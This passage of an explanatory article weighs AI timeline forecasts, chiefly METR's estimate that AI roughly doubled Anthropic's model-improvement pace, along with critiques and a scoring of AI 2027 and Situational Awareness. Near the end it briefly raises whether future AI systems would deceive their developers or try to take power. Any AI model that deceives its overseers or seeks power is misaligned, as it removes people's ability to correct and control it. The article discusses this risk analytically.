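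Lifland and colleagues found that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which they considered somewhat encouraging. They were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2070.

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The post's full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In February, the team had doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

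### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The biggest reason for this change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

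METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

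METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

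The estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document that left out the newest models put the acceleration at 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one big jump, at Claude Mythos, and then a return to the old speed.

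Other choices change the estimate even more. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

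METR also thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It compared how well different curves predicted new data on four measures of AI progress, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period.

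Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and, in general terms, what it was. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, which the AI Futures Project's new forecast also relies on.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would increase the danger by helping other developers speed up too. He wrote in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

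Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could benefit from looking fast. But it had also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled its rate of progress. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up progress "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

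### What a doubled pace would require

The AI Futures Project converted METR's results into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. One way to get roughly that figure is to add 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark estimate to 1, which gives 1.72. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress by that much until about five months later, in spring 2027.

A speed-up of this size in overall AI progress would be much more impressive than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why, step by step, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the report and didn't see the redacted evidence.

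AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress has tripled. If software originally contributed two units and compute one, doubling the total to six requires five units from software, which is 2.5 times as much as before.

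Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, software progress is proportional to the square root of the amount of work if experiments and researchers' work matter equally. Doubling or tripling the speed of progress then requires four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they could without AI.

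Cotra notes that this is close to the researchers' own estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model reported a 12-fold gain on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and an individual's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

The calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold gain unbelievable a reason to doubt the doubling METR found. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated a 1.7-fold gain for all AI research work. In Cotra's model, a 1.7-fold gain speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and AI progress overall by even less. Either AI became far more helpful within a few months, those estimates were much too low, or METR's index is measuring something other than general progress.

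Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects more to the conclusions people drew from the estimate than to the estimate itself. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Blacksmiths using iron tools to make more iron is an example of the weak kind, because people still designed the forges. Ball thinks METR found good evidence of the weak kind and almost none of the strong kind. He suspects that people still choose and specify most of the tasks.

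He also points out that METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation. Running AI that writes code and designs experiments takes a lot of computing power, and companies have bought far more of it since METR's baseline period. Ball names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, who objected to the lack of rigour or to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power.

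If a company has to buy much more computing power to get the extra help, the acceleration may last only as long as its budget keeps growing. But METR saw no major shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident.

### Six ways to reach 2027

The November update doesn't rest on a single extrapolation. The table shows when each method expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

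| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
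| Keep only runs of the team's main model with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look. Several use Anthropic's own test scores, staff surveys or ratings of how much work AI is doing, so one distortion in Anthropic's data could make several dates too early. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements alone can cause an intelligence explosion. But most simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

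The team published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, thought the team's forecast went too far. In a later post on thezvi, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### When the story beats the model

Kokotajlo's August forecast was the most aggressive of the three the team produced with its model, yet it gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. *AI 2027*, written at least 16 months earlier, was only about five months too slow. If METR is right, the older scenario predicted this measure better than a newer model built by some of the same people.

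METR may be wrong. A reader who trusted the August model would start with a 4% chance that the speed-up was real. If METR was ten times as likely to report its result with a real speed-up as without one, the reader should raise that chance to 29%. If it was 50 times as likely, the reader should raise it to 68%. The February 2027 date in the table comes from keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate, which comes close to treating an uncertain measurement as a fact.

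But there is also little reason to trust the 4%. The August model had just failed badly if METR was even roughly right, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't work out why. They had been encouraged in August when three methods gave similar dates, but methods can agree because they share a mistake.

*AI 2027* may also have come close because its errors cancelled out. The team decided in February that the story had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. If so, and if AI's contribution in late 2026 is higher than in the story, that contribution must have grown much faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

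AI 2027 also has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it gave no probability for a 1.7-fold speed-up by spring 2027. Fast progress would make it look accurate, but if progress had been slow, its authors could have pointed to their later median forecasts.

The changes since February are also a reason for caution about pace multipliers. At 65% of the story's pace, a speed-up that the story places in spring 2027 would arrive in about May 2028. METR's estimate suggests that it had already arrived at Anthropic by November 2026, which implies a multiplier of about 1.26. In February, this measure was one of *AI 2027*'s lowest-scoring, but reality now appears to be ahead of the story on it. The change could reflect a real acceleration or how poorly anyone can measure AI's effect on research.

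### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essays are harder to score than *AI 2027* because many of their forecasts are for 2028 or later. He expected the largest training clusters to use about a gigawatt of power in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, when a single cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars. He also expected the computing power used in training to roughly triple each year. If the AI Futures Project is right that by early 2026 no company had clearly used more computing power to train a model than GPT-4.5 required, the largest training runs fell behind that rate, although companies spent heavily on data centres.

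The revenue forecast in Situational Awareness has done well for combined revenue but less well for individual companies. Situational Awareness extended OpenAI's trend of doubling revenue about every six months to reach $10 billion a year by early 2025. That implied a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI missed the $10 billion figure, but growth then sped up, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July 2026. The forecast is wrong if one company had to reach $100 billion, but it could be called nearly right about the size of the market.

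One of Leopold Aschenbrenner's best technical predictions in Situational Awareness was that models would gain a lot from thinking for much longer before they answered. OpenAI released o1 three months later. He had recently worked at OpenAI, however, so the prediction may have been easier for him than for an outsider.

Situational Awareness was less accurate about open models, which anyone can download and run. It predicted that companies would keep their best methods secret, making it much harder for open projects to compete and widening the gaps between the leading laboratories. Companies have become secretive, as Anthropic's redactions show. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to o1 on many tests, and a year later the leading American companies were still within about two months of each other.

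In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete in the AI race, especially by stealing American secrets. DeepSeek's R1 supports his claim that China could compete. It provides little support for his emphasis on theft, because DeepSeek published much of its method and competed without any known theft of a leading American model.

The central claim of *Situational Awareness* is that once AI automates AI research, it could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, a speed-up of at least tenfold. METR's doubling is in the same direction but far smaller, and people were still directing the work, so it is better evidence about the lead-up to that stage than about the stage itself.

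### The chapters that remain untested

The February grading covered only *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. The team has since checked some of the 2026 numbers against events, but the political claims for that year have received much less attention. In one chapter, for example, China brings its leading AI researchers together and builds an enormous data centre beside a nuclear power station. Such claims will be harder to grade than benchmark scores because graders will have to judge what counts as a national project.

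Politics has already departed from *AI 2027* in at least one respect. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Nothing like this happens in the scenario's chapters for 2026. One reader of Second Thoughts also thought *AI 2027* greatly underestimated the unrest that would follow if AI took most people's jobs, and doubted that welfare payments would keep voters calm.

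AI 2027 places China's theft of a leading model, the arrival of superintelligence, and the choice between a race and a slowdown in 2027 or later. Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. METR's report offers some evidence on whether AI research can accelerate, but none on whether the resulting systems would deceive their developers or try to take power, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive on schedule and still do what people ask.

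The new forecasts are also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments hold AI back and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Graders would have to estimate what would have happened without the slowdown, and they would probably disagree.
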